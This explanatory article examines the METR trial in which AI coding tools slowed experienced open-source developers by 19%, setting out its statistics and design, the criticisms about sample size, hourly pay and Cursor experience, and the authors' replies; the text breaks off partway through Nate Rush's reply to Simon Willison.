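# Criticisms of the METR trial in which AI tools slowed expert developers, and the authors' replies

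## The trial, its result and the limits its authors stated

In July 2025 the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) published a randomized trial of AI coding tools. Sixteen experienced programmers worked through 246 ordinary tasks on open-source projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the programmers believed it had saved them time.

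*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported the trial in full, and critics objected at once. Some said that sixteen developers were too few, that hourly pay gave them little reason to hurry, and that many of them had barely used Cursor, the code editor in which most of the AI work took place. Others accepted the measurement but worried that readers could easily apply it to programmers, projects and AI models that the trial had not covered. The dispute concerns both internal validity (whether the trial correctly measured how AI affected these developers on these tasks) and external validity (whether the result holds anywhere else).

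### Why METR ran it

METR studies what AI systems can do and how those abilities might lead to catastrophic harm. One possible cause is a feedback loop in AI research, in which AI tools make researchers much faster, so better tools arrive sooner and speed up the research again. In its recruitment text, METR gave developers this loop as a reason for the study and said that projects relevant to AI research were welcome but not required.

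Most of METR's earlier evidence came from benchmarks, fixed sets of test tasks that a computer can score. In a conference talk, *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, Becker (2025) explained that these leave a gap because the tasks usually sit in a tidy, contained environment and the people who supply the human comparison are skilled but new to the task. A maintainer who has known a codebase for years works faster than they do, and in messier conditions. Surveying researchers is an easier way to learn how much AI speeds up research. In a podcast interview, Complex Systems' *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, Becker said the trial was a reason to put less faith in their answers.

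Earlier experiments on programmers had their own weaknesses. Some used artificial exercises, such as writing a very basic web server. Others measured output in lines of code or completed tasks, which can rise without any more work getting done, because AI may write wordier code and a developer may split one job into two. METR wanted to study real work, using a measure that AI could not inflate.

### The design, step by step

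METR recruited active contributors to large projects through its own contacts and through GitHub, a site that hosts open-source code. On average, the sixteen developers in the analysis had worked on their repository (a project's code and its history) for five years and had made about 1,500 changes to it. The repositories were on average about ten years old and contained 1.1 million lines of code. They included scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, and GHC, a compiler for the language Haskell. The repositories had strict standards, and working on them involved much knowledge that nobody had written down.

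Each developer first listed issues, which are single tasks on a project, such as a bug fix or a new feature. METR asked developers to break any task longer than two hours into smaller ones. For every issue, the developer wrote down how long they expected it to take without AI and with it. In one issue, a function for splitting text into sentences returned the extra exclamation marks in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as separate sentences. The developer expected to need an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it.

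A simulated coin flip then assigned the issue to one of two conditions (a different scheme assigned 25 early issues). On AI-disallowed issues, the developer could not use generative AI, including autocomplete that runs on a language model, but could use ordinary search engines. On AI-allowed issues, the developer could use any AI tool. METR supplied subscriptions to Cursor, a code editor based on VSCode with an AI chat and an agent that can edit files and run commands. The developers mostly used it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic models that were at or near the frontier in early 2025. The exclamation-mark bug was assigned to the AI-disallowed group and took 24 minutes.

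The developers worked on the issues in any order and usually recorded their screens. They submitted each finished change to the project, where a colleague typically reviewed it. Completion time is the active working time they reported up to that review, plus any time they reported spending on the reviewer's requests. METR paid them $150 an hour. In an exit survey, they estimated by what factor AI had changed the time they needed. *Not So Fast*, a detailed early account by a writer whose questions the authors answered (Newman, 2025), places this estimate after each issue, but the paper describes a single estimate at the end of the study.

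In the AI-allowed condition, developers could use AI but did not have to. In 16.4% of the AI-allowed screen recordings that METR labelled in detail, the developer never prompted a model. The trial thus measures the effect of having AI available, which may differ from the effect of using it on every issue. The slowdown is also more surprising because AI use was optional. Developers who notice that the tool is slowing them down can stop using it, so one might expect access to have no effect at worst. Becker and colleagues suggest that the developers kept using AI because they thought it was helping.

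### The measured effect and what people had expected

The paper defines the effect, S, as a ratio of expected times minus one:

S = (expected time with AI allowed ÷ expected time with AI disallowed) − 1

Suppose an issue takes 100 minutes on average when AI is off limits. If it takes 119 minutes when AI is allowed, S is 119/100 − 1, or +19%, a slowdown. If AI had halved the time, S would be −50%. The forecasts look like this on the same scale:

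| Source of the figure | Change in completion time | A 100-minute issue becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| The developers, forecast before the work | −24% | 76 minutes |
| The developers, estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured in the trial | +19% | 119 minutes |

The developers completed 136 AI-allowed and 110 AI-disallowed issues. A plain comparison of average times gives a larger slowdown, +34%, but chance had dealt the AI-allowed group slightly harder work. Before the coin flip, developers had forecast 116 minutes without AI for the issues that ended up there, against 106 for the rest. The headline figure corrects for this with a regression:

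log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

Here T is the time an issue took, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, F is the developer's own forecast of the time without AI, and ε is what remains unexplained. The coefficient β measures the effect of AI access on issues of equal forecast difficulty, and e^β − 1 converts it to a percentage. A β of about 0.17 corresponds to +19%. The correction therefore reduced the estimated slowdown. METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval for this estimate of +2% to +39%, which is the range of effects compatible with the data at that level.

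The developers had a fair idea which issues would take longest. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for AI-allowed issues and 0.59 for AI-disallowed ones. They also had some idea where AI would be useful, since the estimates show no slowdown on the issues for which they had predicted the biggest savings. But they misjudged AI's average effect on completion time, and their view barely changed after they finished the work.

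The authors had expected a speedup too. Reuters (2025) reported that before the study Rush had written down a guess of "a 2x speed up, somewhat obviously", which is −50% on the scale used here. Becker told Complex Systems that his expectations had resembled the experts' and that the first data looked unbelievable. The team went through many hours of screen recordings looking for a fault in the experiment. Their surprise counts against the suspicion that METR designed the trial to embarrass AI tools, though it doesn't show that the measurement was right.

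### Twenty-one possible causes

The paper then examines 21 features of the trial (20 in METR's first announcement) that might have caused the slowdown, and sorts them by the evidence for each. The evidence comes from surveys, interviews, recordings and comparisons between parts of the data.

| Verdict | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| Likely to contribute (5) | over-optimism about AI; developers' familiarity with the repository; its size and complexity; unreliable AI output; unwritten project knowledge that the AI lacks |
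| Unclear (10) | overuse of AI because of the experiment; unrepresentative issues; AI swelling the scope of an issue; the order in which developers did the work; bias in who agreed to take part; trading speed for ease; poor first submissions; below-average use of AI tools; waiting for output; failure to draw the best from the models |
| Unlikely (6) | an unfamiliar editor; cheating or under-use of AI; unfinished issues; the choice of time measure; the choice of statistical method; outdated models |

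For the later half of the issues, developers rated beforehand, from 1 to 5, how much experience they had with that type of task, and the slowdown was larger where the rating was above 3. Developers also told METR that AI helped most with things they did not know, such as a tool they were using for the first time, and helped little where they were experts. Part of the evidence against the AI's reliability is that developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and, on the AI-allowed issues in the labelled recordings, spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output.

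Becker and colleagues describe the analysis as "speculative, suggestive evidence". They warn readers not to rely on any one of these findings, because each comparison uses only some of the trial's 246 issues, and with so many comparisons a few will show a difference by chance. The trial also did not directly test whether expertise explains why these developers fared worse than those in other studies, though the difference it found between more and less familiar tasks lends some support to that idea.

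The authors class ten of the 21 possible causes in the table as experimental artifacts, meaning features of the trial itself that might bias the result or limit its reach. They rate none of the ten as likely but five as unclear, including overuse of AI because of the experiment and bias in who took part. They conclude that artifacts are unlikely to be the main explanation but concede that they cannot rule them out entirely, so the five unclear ones remain open questions for later critics to raise. The likely causes mostly describe expert developers, big old codebases and early-2025 tools, which is why the authors were reluctant to generalize.

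### What the authors declined to claim

An appendix to the paper lists six claims for which the trial provides no evidence:

- **AI fails to speed up many or most software developers.** The authors do not present their developers or repositories as a majority, or even the largest share, of software work.
- **AI fails to speed up people in other fields.** They studied only software development.
- **AI in the near future will fail to speed up developers in this same setting.** Progress is hard to predict, and the preceding five years had brought a great deal of it.
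- **No better way of using existing AI would produce a speedup here.** Cursor drew only modest amounts of text from the models, and better prompts or training on a particular repository might help.
- **Developers with much more AI experience would see no speedup.** The participants seemed competent with the tools, but the authors found it plausible that far more practice would change the result.
- **These developers gain nothing from AI on any task.** The +19% is an average, and the estimates for some individual developers point to a speedup.

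METR made the same point more briefly in its announcement thread on social media, under the words "What we're NOT saying". It said it was not claiming that its setting represents all or even most software engineering, that future models will be no better, or that developers could not get more out of current ones. One author also told a sceptical commenter online that the team "definitely" does not claim that AI broadly slows programmers down.

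Given these disclaimers, the trial cannot show that AI either slows down or speeds up the typical programmer. The paper calls its results "consistent with" large gains on small new projects, but this is a weak claim because the trial included few conditions that could have contradicted it. The authors went a little further in public. According to Reuters, they did not expect the slowdown to apply to junior engineers or to people working in code they do not know. This is reasonable given how the results varied with familiarity, but it is still a forecast, and the trial had just shown that forecasts about AI and programming can be badly wrong.

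The authors were firmer in warning that the result could be out of date. Becker told Complex Systems that the setting was "extremely weird" and that most of the work was done in February and March 2025, so the finding might not have held even by the time the paper came out. By February 2026, METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had in early 2025.

### How METR tried to prevent overgeneralization

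In August 2025 METR published a post about how it had chosen its words. The team had weighed two headlines, one saying that developers overestimate how much AI helps them and the other saying that AI slowed these developers down. The first was statistically safer, because the confidence interval for the measured effect comes close to zero but stays far from the developers' own estimates. METR also expected the overestimate to appear in more settings than the slowdown.

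METR chose to emphasize the slowdown because it was confident in the trial's internal validity and thought that "overestimate" alone would obscure a real, measured effect. It also worried about its own bias. Many of its researchers believe that AI is advancing fast, and METR's earlier work on the length of tasks that AI can complete supported that view. If that belief overstates AI's progress, playing down an awkward result would have misled everyone. The argument is good, but it depends on confidence in the trial's internal validity, which critics of the sample and the pay dispute.

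METR put the qualifications to its claim in the title and subtitle of the main chart because it assumed many people would see only the chart. They covered the developers' experience, the size and complexity of the projects, and the number of people and tasks. METR had learned to do this from its earlier paper on task length, which many readers took to be about all tasks, though it was about software tasks that a computer can score. That paper included the caveats, but METR wished it had made them plainer in places such as the blog post.

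Becker told Complex Systems that he had feared a public verdict of "AI bad" and was pleasantly surprised by how carefully people read the result. The press was less consistent. In the *Fortune* article *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time*, Rogelberg (2026) noted the small sample and the authors' reluctance to make sweeping claims, and quoted Rush's plea, "Let's make high-quality measurements." But Rogelberg also wrote that the AI tools were "brand new" to the participants, while the paper reports that 93% of them had used tools like ChatGPT before the trial and 44% had used Cursor.

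## Sample size, hourly pay and the measurement of time

The most common objection to the trial is that sixteen people are too few. Fortune, for example, called the sample "small and non-generalizable", which are two separate problems. The slowdown could be due to chance because the sample is small, or it could be real for these developers but not for others because the sample is unrepresentative.

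The number of issues, 246, matters most for judging how much luck affected the result, because METR randomized issues rather than developers. If METR had given AI to eight developers and withheld it from the other eight, one unusually fast programmer could have skewed the result. In the actual trial, every developer worked under both conditions, so a fast programmer shortened the times on both sides of the comparison. Chance still determined which of a developer's issues allowed AI, but its effect tends to even out over 246 issues.

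For conclusions about developers in general, the relevant sample size is the 16 developers in the trial, and how METR recruited them matters even more. It advertised on Reddit and also used its contacts and GitHub, and 51 people filled in a survey of interest. METR kept about 20 who knew their projects well and could take part, and several of those left early. Because METR did not choose them at random from experienced open-source developers, no formula can generalize the result to that wider group. Recruiting 160 people in the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not solve this problem.

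### How far the slowdown lies from zero

On the logarithmic scale that the regression uses, the measured +19% is ln 1.19, or about 0.174, and its 95% confidence interval of +2% to +39% runs from 0.020 to 0.329. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so one standard error is about 0.079. That gives two distances:

- From the measured effect to no effect: 0.174 ÷ 0.079 ≈ 2.2 standard errors.
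- From the measured effect to the developers' own estimate of −20%, which is −0.223 on the log scale: (0.174 + 0.223) ÷ 0.079 ≈ 5.0 standard errors.

If AI made no difference, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 3% of the time. That is fair but not overwhelming evidence of a slowdown. The evidence that developers misjudged the effect is much stronger.

The second calculation uses −20% as an exact number, although it is an average of survey answers and has its own uncertainty. That uncertainty would have to be large to matter. The self-estimate would need a standard error of about 0.19, more than twice that of the measured effect, to reduce the gap to about two standard errors.

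The way METR asked the question may be a bigger weakness. A psychologist who studies software teams pointed out that developers forecast each issue separately but afterwards gave a single figure for the whole study, which the most recent issues may have influenced. The instructions also called the study a "Human Uplift Pilot", a name that might lead people to report a speedup. Becker told Complex Systems that the experiment showed people's reports are unreliable, but was too small to show that they are systematically too optimistic.

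The confidence interval for the slowdown also depends on how the uncertainty is calculated. By default, Becker and colleagues use HC3 standard errors, which allow some issues to be less predictable than others. But issues from the same developer may resemble one another, in which case the 246 issues hold less information than 246 unrelated ones would. Clustering the errors by developer allows for this and gave similar results. A two-stage bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws developers from the sixteen and then issues from each developer, gave a somewhat wider interval. Becker and colleagues argue that clustering is not clearly necessary, since they did not sample developers at random and they randomized issues rather than developers. That is reasonable if the question concerns these sixteen people, but the wider interval is better for conclusions about similar developers. The choice matters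 because a standard error only 12% larger would make the interval include zero.

Other ways of calculating the slowdown do not make it smaller. Comparing average times directly gives a slowdown of 34%, or roughly 22% after dividing out the difference of about 9% in forecast difficulty. The remaining gap from the main estimate probably comes from that estimate's use of logarithms, which reduces the influence of a few very long issues.

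A cruder check does not use the regression's interval. Twelve of the sixteen developers had individual estimates that indicated a slowdown. If a slowdown and a speedup were equally likely for each developer, twelve or more slowdowns would occur about 4% of the time.

The trial's results can contradict the sixteen developers' average belief about whether AI sped them up, but the estimate for any one person is very noisy. The busiest developer contributed 28 issues and the least busy only two, one in each condition. Ruben Bloom, a participant who discussed the trial publicly, obtained his own range from the authors, −40% to +200%. A task that takes him 100 minutes without AI might therefore take anywhere from 60 to 300 minutes with it, a range too wide to show whether AI slowed him down. When a reader suggested this proved his memory of being faster wrong, one of the authors disagreed and called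 the individual effects "so, so noisy".

### The statistical model and the order of work

The computer scientist Ben Recht (2025) did not want to call the study a randomized controlled trial, since it has no separate control group. He also rejected its error bars, arguing that they rest on a model that cannot be true. In his paraphrase, the time for an issue equals the developer's estimate multiplied by a constant for the AI condition and by a random "fudge factor". This assumes that AI changes everyone's time by the same proportion and that the fudge factors are independent of one another. But developers chose the order of their work, and might be tired by the fourth task or quicker with a new tool by the eighth.

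The complaint about the control group is mostly about terminology, because the AI-disallowed issues serve as the comparison. The assumption of equal effects also matters less than Recht suggests, because AI use was allowed or disallowed at random, so the regression estimates an average effect even if the effect varies between people and issues.

Variation does matter when converting the result from logarithms back to minutes. The authors note in their appendix that the conversion is exact only if the unexplained variation is unrelated to whether AI was allowed. AI might well make work more erratic, with quick successes and long failures. The slowdown in average minutes would then probably be larger than 19%.

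Recht's point about order is harder to answer. Fatigue and practice don't bias the comparison if AI-allowed and AI-disallowed issues are equally likely to come early or late, but the developers knew which issues allowed AI before they decided what to do next. Becker and colleagues describe two ways this could distort the result. Developers might tackle AI-disallowed issues while fresh and leave AI-allowed ones for when they were tired, and the AI-allowed issues would then take longer even if AI helped. They might also learn something about the code on an AI-allowed issue that sped up a later AI-disallowed one. No developer told METR that they had ordered their work by energy level, but the authors could not see everyone's whole working day and do not rule it out. Randomizing the order as well would have removed this source of bias but made the work less natural.

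Recht would have been satisfied with the mean and standard deviation of the times in each condition. That summary needs fewer assumptions, but it would have given the +34% figure, which is worse for AI. Recht also asked METR to release a simple table listing developer, condition and time, so that others could run their own checks. METR (2025) listed data and code alongside the paper in its progress report for that summer. Although Recht doubted the error bars, he accepted that people are far too optimistic about how much these tools will raise productivity.

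### Hourly pay

METR paid developers $150 an hour, so a developer who took longer earned more. Several readers thought this spoiled the trial, and one suggested a flat fee for each task with a bonus for speed.

However, working slowly would not by itself make AI appear to slow developers down, because METR paid the same rate in both conditions. The table shows the effect on an issue that would take 100 minutes without AI if the developer did not work slowly.

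| Situation | AI-disallowed | AI-allowed | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has no effect; developers pad both by 20% | 120 min | 120 min | 0% |
| AI saves 20%; nobody pads | 100 min | 80 min | −20% |
| AI saves 20%; developers pad both by 20% | 120 min | 96 min | −20% |
| AI saves 20%; developers pad only AI-allowed work, by 49% | 100 min | 119 min | +19% |

If developers paid by the hour padded their time by the same proportion with and without AI, the measured effect would not change. Adding the same number of minutes to both conditions would hide part of a real speedup but could not turn it into a slowdown. With 15 extra minutes on each side, for example, a true 20% reduction in completion time would look like a 17% reduction. Hourly pay could explain the slowdown only if developers padded their time much more when AI was allowed. If AI had no effect, padding must have lengthened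 the AI-allowed issues by 19% relative to the others. If AI reduced completion time by 20%, as the developers estimated, the figure rises to 49%.

Developers have more opportunity to slack off when they use AI, because they have to wait while it writes code. One participant told METR that he spent that time on Twitter. Another said he never waited more than about 20 seconds. Bloom wrote that in his usual work he had lost much of AI's benefit by looking at social media while a prompt ran and staying there long after it finished. He added that this happened much less during the study, when he was more conscientious.

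In the AI-allowed recordings that METR labelled in detail, developers spent about 4% of their time waiting for AI. That is roughly five minutes of a 119-minute issue, and removing it would still leave a slowdown of about 14%. Developers also spent a somewhat larger share of their time idle when AI was allowed, which fits the objection better than the waiting time does.

These recordings are a weak test of whether developers inflated their hours, though. METR labelled shorter recordings first and then excluded any issue whose reported time differed from the recording by more than 20%. That exclusion could have removed some of the issues with inflated times.

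Bloom also said that the pay gave him no reason to work slowly, because it went to his employer and he was too busy to drag out a task for a little more money. His case is weak evidence about developers who kept the money. But METR's instructions limited the temptation by capping paid development at around 40 hours per person, so a developer with enough issues to fill those hours earned nothing extra by working slowly.

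Becker and colleagues defend hourly pay on the grounds that a bonus for each completed issue might lead developers to split their work into smaller issues to collect more bonuses, or to lower their standards to finish sooner. They expect that hourly pay did little beyond persuading people to take part. The worry about splitting is not very convincing, since developers had to define their issues before random assignment, and smaller issues would have ended up in both conditions. The worry about quality is more serious, because if AI makes it easier to produce a quick but poor solution, the bonus could have made AI look faster than it is for careful work.

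One of the authors gave a different reason in an online reply. The team chose hourly pay to make the trial as realistic as possible, because its earlier research on the length of tasks that AI can complete had been more open to doubt about realism than about measurement. That explains the choice but does not show that pay had no effect. On the evidence available, hourly pay probably lengthened some tasks, but it seems unlikely to have caused enough extra padding to produce the whole slowdown.

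### Overuse of AI

Developers knew they were in an experiment about AI, and some may have used it more than they normally would. Writing in Second Thoughts, Newman called the lack of blinding the design's only significant departure from the scientific gold standard. Blinding was impossible because there is no placebo for a coding assistant. Newman thought the researchers had found evidence against this bias, but the paper's own conclusion is less certain.

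After the study, METR asked developers whether they had used AI as they normally would, experimented with it, or used it as much as possible. Becker and colleagues write in the text that comparing these groups shows no clear effect, but in the chart's caption they write that developers who experimented or used AI as much as possible slowed down more than those who used it normally. Both statements can be true if the estimates differ but their uncertainty ranges overlap widely, which is likely when sixteen people are divided into groups.

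Several developers also said the study had sometimes led them to use AI unproductively. If the difference in the chart is real, the trial overstates how much AI slowed these developers in their ordinary work. The comparison cannot show by how much, because developers chose how they used AI and may have differed in other ways.

### Dropped issues and reported times

Randomization gives a fair comparison only if developers finish the issues they receive. If they gave up on hard issues when they could not use AI, the remaining AI-disallowed issues would be easier, and AI would look slow by comparison. METR therefore asked developers to commit to every issue after the assignment, but three developers left seven AI-disallowed issues unfinished, and four left six AI-allowed ones.

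Those numbers are small and nearly equal. The slowdown was 21% among developers who finished all their issues and 42% among those who finished all their AI-disallowed issues, so excluding developers who had skipped AI-disallowed issues did not eliminate it.

Developers also dropped 24 issues on purpose, eleven of them because they proved too hard. These deserve more suspicion, since AI may sometimes make it possible to finish an issue that would otherwise be too hard. The developers said that AI did not affect their decisions, and METR reached the same conclusion after reviewing the issues. This kind of dropout became a bigger concern in METR's follow-up study, which paid $50 an hour, because some developers left AI-disallowed tasks undone. METR has since suggested shorter, more intense experiments, possibly with higher pay.

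The developers reported their own completion times, so METR checked the result by recalculating the effect from the total length of the screen recordings. On the issues where both measures were available, the estimated increase in completion time with AI allowed was 25% from the recordings and 24% from the developers' reports. This is good evidence that developers did not write down too many minutes for AI-allowed work. It cannot show whether they worked at their normal pace while recording. It also cannot show how they counted time when they worked on several issues at once, as they sometimes did, because a recording left running during other work would also be too long.

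Twenty-seven issues had not been reviewed by the end of the study, so METR gave each the average review time for its condition. It then tried two extreme alternatives, adding an hour of work to these issues in one condition and none in the other. The slowdown was 14% or 23%, depending on which condition received the extra hour.

METR also found that developers had used AI in three of 54 labelled recordings of issues where it was disallowed, apparently by accident in at least one case. It excluded another developer entirely for widespread cheating. The few remaining cases would make the two conditions more alike, so they are more likely to hide an effect of AI than to create one.

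### Why developers did not just stop using AI

Because using AI was optional, developers could have avoided a slowdown by ignoring it. David Rein, a co-author of the paper, offered two explanations for why they kept using it.

One explanation for why developers used AI even though it slowed them down is that they wrongly believed it was saving them time. They had no direct way to notice the mistake, because a developer cannot compare how long the same issue takes with and without AI. Even someone with accurate beliefs about AI in general can lose time by trying it, because they learn that it will fail on a particular issue only after trying it. One participant told METR that he "wasted at least an hour" trying to solve an issue with AI before he undid all the changes and wrote the code himself.

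Rein's other explanation is that developers accepted slower work because it was easier. After the study, 69% of developers kept using Cursor, which gives this some support. One said working with AI felt like less effort, and another said he hadn't really thought about some of the problems, but a third noticed no difference in effort. METR also asked developers to rate the effort of each finished issue from 1 to 5, and these ratings could test the idea more directly than interviews.

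This explanation also suggests a more plausible version of the objection about pay. On AI-allowed issues, developers could choose a slower but more comfortable way of working without cheating or deliberately stalling, and because they were paid by the hour, they lost no money by doing so. They did not have that option on AI-disallowed issues. With a fixed fee for each issue, some of them might have put up with more effort to finish sooner, and the measured slowdown might have been smaller.

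## Cursor experience and the learning curve

The developers may also have lost time because they had not yet learned to use the AI well. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, pressed this objection hardest, calling METR's analysis "wildly misleading". His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Using Cursor well is a different skill from prompting a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and practice with a chatbot helps little with Cursor.
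2. Learning to use Cursor well takes more than a week.
3. All but one of the sixteen developers had used Cursor for less than a week.
4. The one exception worked faster with AI.
5. The trial therefore measured people learning a new tool, and it is almost no evidence about experienced users.

The programmer Simon Willison offered a milder explanation on the discussion site Hacker News and repeated it in a July 2025 post on his blog. He suspected that AI coding tools take much more practice than most people expect, and that developers who try to fit them into their existing habits slow down while they learn. He did not accuse METR of misleading anyone, and his explanation does not depend on a sharp distinction between Cursor and chatbots.

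If Shear or Willison is right, the trial correctly found that these developers took longer with AI, but the slowdown would shrink or vanish with practice.

### Whether practice with chatbots carries over

David Rein replied to Shear with figures on the developers' experience with language models of any kind. Seven of the sixteen had used them for hundreds of hours, seven for 10 to 100 hours, and two for 1 to 10 hours. Rein thought it fair to call this "moderate AI experience". Seven developers (44%) had used Cursor before, and about three already used it as their main editor. Over half had used GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that works inside a code editor. Shear's description of the participants as people who had almost never used AI tools is therefore right only if "AI tools" means editors like Cursor.

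Rein guessed that he and Shear would have to agree to disagree. Shear replied that lumping chatbot and Cursor experience together invalidated the headline result, but he was glad to have found the source of the disagreement. He expected little skill to carry over from chatbots to Cursor, while the authors expected a lot.

Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among developers who had used Cursor before and those who had not. That counts against the idea that using Cursor for the first time caused the slowdown, but it does little to answer Shear's argument, because he regarded most of the earlier Cursor users as beginners too. Becker and colleagues also saw no difference between developers with and without chatbot experience, but only one developer lacked such experience, so the comparison could hardly have detected a difference.

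A better argument for the authors' view is that Cursor's chat sends prompts to the same models people use through a website, so knowing how to describe a problem to a model should help in both places. Developers used the chat on 48% of AI-allowed issues. They used Cursor's agent on 55% of those issues, and Shear's case is stronger there because a developer has to direct and check an AI that takes many steps on its own.

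METR trained each developer in a 30-minute call, in which they had to show that they could give the agent a file, ask for a change, accept it and undo it. METR later sent occasional tips, such as a reminder to point the agent to the relevant files. *Reading the METR Productivity Study* argues that this training made the developers functional but not fluent, like a carpenter who has worked for years with hand tools and gets a power saw on the first morning. The comparison is reasonable for developers who were new to Cursor, but it does not explain why those who already knew the editor fared no better.

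An unfamiliar layout or missing keyboard shortcuts are unlikely to explain the slowdown. Some developers normally worked in a very different editor and switched to Cursor only for issues where AI was allowed, which could have slowed them down even if the AI helped. But the slowdown was still 24% among developers who used comparable editors in both conditions.

### What the first 50 hours show

If developers were losing time because they were still learning Cursor, they should have improved as the trial went on. But the slowdown stayed about the same when Becker and colleagues left out each developer's first AI-allowed issue, then the first two, and so on up to the first eight.

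This test gets weak towards the end because the developers completed an average of only 8.5 AI-allowed issues each, and seven of them completed eight or fewer. By the paper's counts, dropping each developer's first eight leaves only 29 AI-allowed issues from nine developers. The result makes it unlikely that the developers just needed a few tasks to get used to the tool, but 29 issues are too few to rule out a modest improvement.

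Becker and colleagues also grouped the issues by how many hours of Cursor experience the developer had by then, counting both earlier use and work on AI-allowed issues during the trial. They found no clear improvement over the first 50 hours. Rein estimated that each developer spent around 20 hours on AI-allowed work, so someone new to Cursor would have finished the trial well short of 50. The later part of the curve therefore comes mostly from people who had already used Cursor when they joined, so it compares different developers rather than following the same ones as they learn.

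Even if the trial reliably showed no improvement over 50 hours of Cursor use, gains could still come later. Learning may follow a J-curve, in which performance falls while people experiment with a tool and rises above its old level only once they have changed how they work. An audience member at Becker's (2025) talk, *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity*, recalled that Meta had seen this pattern after giving its programmers AI agents, with gains arriving after three or six months. This account is second-hand and concerns another company's data. But 50 hours is little more than a week of full-time work, and a trial that mostly covers the first week would miss gains that take three months to appear.

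Becker agreed that a J-curve was possible but doubted that it explained much of the gap between what people expected and what METR measured. He put little weight on the charts because the groups were so small. The screen recordings persuaded him more. After watching many hours of them, he thought the developers prompted sensibly, sometimes better than he did, and he saw no advanced technique that they were missing.

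This is useful evidence that the developers were not incompetent with AI. It is weaker evidence against a high skill ceiling, because Becker was judging them by his own standard. If fluent use takes hundreds of hours and METR's staff had not reached it either, they might not have noticed that the developers lacked it. A person who advised METR on the paper's statistics added that 14 of the 16 developers rated themselves average or better at Cursor by the end of the trial. Those ratings may be unreliable, because the same developers misjudged whether AI was saving them time.

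### The developer with more than 50 hours

Shear and Willison both pointed to the one developer in the original paper with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience. For issues in the over-50-hour group, Becker and colleagues estimated that AI reduced completion time by about 25%. They wrote that Cursor might have a high skill ceiling, but warned that they had too little data for a strong conclusion.

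Then a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. In a footnote added after publication, Becker and colleagues state that including this developer in the over-50-hours group moves the group's estimate from about −25% to about 0%. They left the chart unchanged to treat all developers' original reports alike.

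Becker apparently described the same person in his talk. This developer had used Cursor as their main editor in 2024 and had logged 140 hours in it with time-tracking software. They gave a cautious estimate of 50 hours, however, which put them in the 30-to-50-hour group.

The correction weakens two of Shear's premises, because at least two developers had more than a week of Cursor experience, and they did not both get faster. If the two had counted equally, the second would have to be slowed by about 33% to cancel the first one's gain (0.75 × 1.33 ≈ 1). Shear was using the figures METR had published at the time, but his best evidence depended on how one person had reported their hours.

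An average effect of zero is still better than a 19% slowdown, which gives the objection some support. It is also roughly what one would expect if experience mainly teaches people when not to use AI. But two people are far too few to test this, especially since each developer's estimate is very noisy.

The developers' hours of Cursor experience are also uncertain. An audience member suggested to Becker that the developer already in the top group might have underestimated their experience too, and that with accurate hours for everyone, the gain might reappear at a higher number of hours. Becker found this plausible and returned to his view that nobody should put much trust in any of these charts.

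Accounts of the trial give other figures for developers who were faster with AI. Shear wrote that the developer with over a week of Cursor experience was 20% faster. He probably rounded the −25% in the chart, since he also rounded the overall slowdown to 20%. According to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025), Quentin Anthony, a participant who trains AI models, took 38% less time with AI and was one of four developers whom AI sped up.

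*Cursor makes developers less effective?*, published in The Pragmatic Engineer, identifies Anthony as the developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience. There are reasons to doubt this. Becker and colleagues do not name that developer, and The Decoder reports that Anthony prefers to send requests directly to a model through its API, which would be odd for someone with unusually long experience of Cursor. The article also gives 44% as the share of developers who had never used Cursor, when it is the share who had. It is safer to treat −25% and −38% as estimates for two different things, and possibly two different people.

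### How Quentin Anthony uses AI

In an interview with Engineering Enablement, a newsletter on developer productivity, Anthony himself said that what mattered was whether a task suited the model, an explanation that has little to do with Cursor. He called the other participants solid developers. Suitable tasks include writing tests and documentation and tidying existing code. He does not trust AI with GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics chips, partly because models were trained on few examples of such code.

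Anthony also limits how long he will try. If a model has not produced a working function in about ten minutes, he writes it himself and may return later with a different model. Developers are tempted to keep going because giving up makes half an hour of failed attempts feel wasted. Anthony thinks this is also why people overestimate the time they save. They enjoy going back and forth with an AI more than grinding through a bug alone, and they remember the moment it worked more clearly than the time it took.

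Long chats fill up with irrelevant material that makes the model's answers worse, a problem known as context rot. When the model starts to repeat itself, he asks for a summary and begins a new chat with it. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, he thinks people spend 30 minutes scrolling through social media while they wait for a 30-second response, and he tries to fill the wait with a related subtask or a short email.

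If Anthony is right, using AI well is a skill that people have to learn, which supports Willison. But hardly any of that skill is specific to Cursor. Choosing suitable tasks, stopping early and starting a fresh chat matter just as much on a chatbot's website, so Anthony's account is hard to reconcile with Shear's claim that little carries over from chatbots to Cursor.

His evidence is also limited. He told Engineering Enablement that he had worked on GPT-NeoX, a library for training language models, and the paper lists only one developer on that project, with five issues in each condition. A −38% estimate from ten issues could be largely due to luck, and it cannot show whether his habits caused the gain or his tasks happened to suit AI.

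A survey of about 200 software engineers by The Pragmatic Engineer also gives some support to the learning-curve argument. Engineers who had used AI tools for less than six months were more likely to view them negatively, which may be because they were still learning to use them. But people who dislike a tool also tend to give it up early, so those still using it after six months would be more positive even if nobody had improved.

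### Rush's reply to Willison

Nate Rush answered Willison on Hacker News with five points. The first was that developers in earlier studies had worked faster with AI even though they had similar or less experience with their tools. A learning curve alone therefore cannot explain why METR got a different result.

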